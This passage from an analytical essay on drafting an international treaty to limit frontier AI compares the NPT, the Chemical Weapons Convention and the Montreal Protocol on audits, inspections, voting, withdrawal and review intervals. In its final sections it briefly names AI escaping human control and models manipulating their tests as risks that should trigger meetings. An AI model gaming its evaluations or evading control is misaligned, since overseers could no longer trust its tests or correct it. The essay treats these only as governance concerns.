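| If a state fails | No set response | Members can suspend its rights | Help first, then warnings or suspension of rights |

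The vagueness of Article VI therefore looks like a bigger fault in the NPT than its division of states into two classes. The other two treaties imposed their precise duties most heavily on the states that had created most of the danger, whereas the NPT imposes them on the states without nuclear weapons.

Both treaties also covered things that were easier to give up. In 1985, years before the convention, the United States had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons because they were old and of little military use. CFC manufacturers could sell substitutes. Frontier AI is more valuable to the states that have it, so firm wording alone would probably achieve less.

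### Duties with a date and a number

Article VI requires states to pursue negotiations in good faith, which is very hard to measure. An AI agreement could instead require a register of large data centres within six months, a list of approved auditors within a year and an audit of every large training run within eighteen months. The first steps can be useful even if they achieve little themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, destroying the first 1 percent of a stockpile made hardly anyone safer, but a state that missed that step revealed a problem seven years before the final deadline.

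A state can meet measurable duties without addressing the real danger. It could register every data centre and audit every training run while its auditors asked the wrong questions. Deadlines can also prove unrealistic, and then the other parties must either punish an honest failure or let the deadline lose its force. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention chose to be lenient in 2011, which worked out reasonably well because the late states kept destroying their weapons.

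### Inspecting the leaders too

Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states choose which of their sites to offer for inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened the stockpiles of states that possessed chemical weapons to inspectors. It also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" at any location in another member's territory. The 41-member Executive Council can stop such an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

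This is much stronger than the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would let the United States and China each block an inspection of a suspected secret site. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government would be embarrassed if it accused a rival and inspectors found nothing. Routine inspections are probably more reliable because they don't require an accusation.

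Leading states have accepted intrusive checks before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. The superpowers, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. An AI agreement could similarly begin with commercial data centres. But if military sites stayed exempt for long, a government could move its most sensitive training there.

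### A class that states can enter and leave

The NPT's cut-off date permanently closed the class of nuclear-weapon states. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead puts destruction duties on any member that has chemical weapons. Albania joined in 1994 and took on these duties in 2003, when it acknowledged having sixteen tons of chemical weapons. The duties ended in 2007, when it finished destroying them.

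An AI agreement could require a yearly public list of capability-holders, based on whichever measure of compute or capability the parties chose. A state would join the list when a developer on its territory, or one of its companies abroad, passed the threshold. It could leave after two years below the threshold.

Such a list would tempt states to stay just under the limit. A state might also leave the list only because the threshold had risen, while its old models remained as dangerous as before, a problem that does not arise with chemical weapons. Its duty to protect those models from theft should therefore continue after it leaves the list.

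### What other states could withhold

States without nuclear weapons lost their main leverage in 1995, when they agreed to make the NPT permanent. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries a more limited kind of leverage. Its Article 5 recognises that their ability to comply depends on the money and technology that industrial countries have promised. If a developing country cannot comply because this help is inadequate, it can notify the protocol's secretariat. Nobody can then begin non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider the case.

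An AI agreement could link duties in the same way, so that other states had to enforce chip controls only if the leading states completed their audits and paid into a fund. But if the United States skipped its audits and Malaysia responded by no longer tracking chips, the world would have both unaudited models and untracked chips. The 1995 threat to let the NPT lapse had the same flaw.

Withholding privileges that have little to do with safety would be safer. The parties could, for example, suspend a leading state's vote or have the other members decide every four years whether to renew its reserved council seat. Neither threat would matter much to a government that expected a decisive lead in AI, but carrying them out would not add to the danger.

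### Questions that leaders have to answer

Even the best version of the reporting proposal at the 2026 NPT conference would have let other parties question the nuclear-weapon states only once every five years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation at any time, and the other must answer within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can ask for a further explanation, and the Executive Council may call in experts to help obtain it. The member can then request a special session of the Council.

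A leading AI state could give a false answer, but investigators can disprove a specific statement, such as "no company here has begun a run of that size since June", more easily than a general claim of good faith. Rivals might also use questions to learn trade secrets or to harass a competitor. An international staff could read the confidential material and tell the other parties only whether it supported the answer.

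### A vote that no single state can stop

The NPT's conferences can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote but never have, so one determined state can block a text. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also try for consensus first, but they vote when that fails. They suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15 over the opposition of Russia, which could have vetoed such a measure in the UN Security Council.

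The Montreal Protocol has a voting rule designed for two unequal groups. If consensus fails, the parties can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds everyone about six months later without further ratification. The parties have always reached consensus, but a state that refuses to compromise knows that the others could outvote it.

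In an AI agreement, the effect of this rule would depend on which states counted as capability-holders. If only the United States and China did, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. With five members, such as those two plus the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, any three would form a majority. The wider group makes sense because all five have an important role in producing frontier AI or its chips.

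A leading state that lost an important vote might leave the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by separating technical changes from new obligations. One state can block an amendment to the main text by voting against it, but two-thirds of those voting can change most technical details in the annexes. An AI agreement could similarly let a majority set compute thresholds and testing methods but require each state's consent for a new duty.

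### Would the leading states join?

Leading states may refuse these terms. The superpowers refused firmer duties in 1967, which is partly why Article VI is so loosely worded. The United States and China could easily do the same with AI, and an agreement without them would leave out the most capable models.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, explains that if American companies slowed down while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose its advantage, and that China fears the reverse. It makes sense for either country to slow down only if it is confident that the other will too. The heaviest duties could therefore begin only once both had joined, though each could then delay them by staying out.

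Other states could also put leading AI states at a disadvantage if they stay out. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and none had to come from a leading state. The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect. If the United States had stayed out, American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions, and Americans could not have worked as inspectors. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with non-members.

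This would be harder with AI, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. Other countries' best leverage is access to their customers. The European Union, India and Brazil could together require that AI services sold to their citizens come from audited developers. That would matter to companies that need revenue, but it would also hurt these countries if their own businesses lost access to the best models.

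The best compromise is probably a precise duty that requires little at first. An audit delays a company, while a ban on larger models might make its business plan unworkable. If leading states will accept either an audit that other governments can verify or a vague promise to stop building larger models, but not both, those governments should prefer the audit.

### When should the limits end?

A leading state might also accept strict limits more readily if it knew how they could end. Few proposals address this in detail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the compute anyone may use to train a model. In this scenario, a few states outside the agreement could still build frontier AI, and no member can remotely switch off another's chips. The paper then compares several kinds of conditions for relaxing the cap.

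A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the risk may be no lower when the date arrives. Developers who expected the limits to end could also use the time to prepare to expand. Progress in safety research is a more accurate test of whether the limits are still needed, but governments would find it harder to agree on whether enough had been made.

Finke's recommendation combines the two. The limits would apply for five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

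The idea comes from the ozone negotiations. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised mainly to do research, and they agreed on binding limits in Montreal two years later. Finke puts limits first because AI is developing much faster than ozone damage did.

The proposal is weakest if the parties still disagree after five years. In 1995 the nuclear-weapon states wanted the NPT to continue, but a limit on frontier AI mainly restricts the leading states, and its expiry would free them from it. A leading state that disliked the agreement could therefore reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could approve the conditions if unanimity seemed too unlikely, but this would not help if that subset included the state that wanted the limits to end.

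The limits could instead continue until enough parties agreed to relax them, much as Indonesia proposed for the NPT in 1995. This would protect the other states better, but leading states would be less willing to sign, and an overcautious organisation could hold back useful AI for years.

States could leave Finke's agreement early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. The withdrawal clause is mainly meant to let members respond if an outsider starts to catch up, and Finke would omit it if no outsider could build frontier AI. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long.

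Four months' notice is one month more than the NPT requires, but still short. Roughly 70 percent of the 86 agreements in a survey that Finke cites require longer notice. The Ban Treaty requires twelve months, and a state in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. Short notice helps members respond to an outsider, but it also helps a member that has been planning to leave. That member could start building a data centre on the day it gave notice and have it ready when its duties ended.

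Two additions would reduce the danger while still letting states leave. Inspectors could keep full access throughout the notice period, and any chips a state had acquired under the agreement could remain under inspection after it left. The second addition would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, but it would give the other members clear legal grounds to stop supplying more chips.

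### One duty, drafted twice

Suppose governments agree that an outside auditor should examine a company's best model before the company trains a stronger one. In the style of Article VI, the duty might read:

> Each of the Parties undertakes to pursue in good faith effective measures relating to the independent audit of advanced AI systems at an early date.

A firmer version needs more words. The numbers in this one are only illustrations:

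> (1) From 1 January 2028, no Party shall allow any developer under its jurisdiction, including its own agencies, to begin a training run above the listed threshold until an approved auditor has examined the developer's most capable model for at least 45 days and delivered a written report. (2) The auditor shall send a summary to every Party within 10 days. The responsible Party shall answer any Party's written questions within 10 days. (3) If a run begins without a report, the responsible Party shall stop it within 72 hours and shall have no vote until the auditor delivers the report.

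Suppose a company begins a large run on 1 March, and the auditor delivers the report on 20 March. Under the first version, the company's government could reply that it had held two conferences on auditing and was making progress, and other states would have to show that it was insincere. Under the second version, other states could prove a breach from the two dates alone, and the government would have three days to stop the run.

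The second version still has a large gap because it requires a report from the auditor but not the auditor's approval. A company could receive an alarming report and begin training anyway. Baker's example agreement required approval, which would be safer. But governments would resist giving an outsider that power, especially over military projects, so negotiators might have to settle for the report. Other states would at least learn about the danger before the stronger model existed.

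A precise clause makes a known breach easy to prove but does little to uncover a hidden one, so the rest of the agreement must enable inspectors to find undeclared training runs. It must also ensure that somebody chooses honest auditors and keeps the threshold current.

### How much could change between reviews?

The NPT's five-year review interval would probably be far too long for AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that AI's "time horizon" on its largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

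Five years is 60 months, and 60 divided by 3.6 is about 17 doublings. The table shows the same calculation for other intervals.

| Time between reviews | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | About 3 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 5 years | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. The longest time horizon METR has measured for a public model is 27 hours, and 100,000 times that is more than 1,300 years of full-time work for one person. No one could test a model on such a task, and an agreement that limited training would presumably slow the trend. But even if the time horizon doubled only once a year, it would grow 32-fold in the five years between NPT-style reviews. The three-year interval in the draft by Scher and colleagues also looks long.

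A standing body could respond faster. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a conference of all members every year, a council that meets between conferences, and a permanent staff. If a third of the members support a request for a special session, the session must normally begin within 30 days. The NPT has no comparable council or staff of its own.

Standing bodies fail if members stop attending. The United States and Russia had a commission to settle disputes under New START, and it made decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that, as of January 2023, Russia had not met with the commission since October 2021. An AI council would therefore need rules that let it continue without an absent member.

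Governments could also agree in advance on events that trigger a meeting. Wagman proposes early warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research without human help, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of compute. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards, specified development steps would slow or pause. This would be quicker than waiting for the next review, and governments would not have to negotiate a general limit on the pace of AI development.

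Governments may disagree, however, about whether a warning sign has appeared, and the leading state would usually have most of the evidence. Auditors inside the companies could report directly to the council, and the rules could let a third of the members demand a meeting even without a confirmed sign. The council could handle urgent risks and update the thresholds, and a conference of all members could meet every year to question the leading states. A shared fund could pay for the help that small countries with few AI experts would need to prepare for such frequent meetings.
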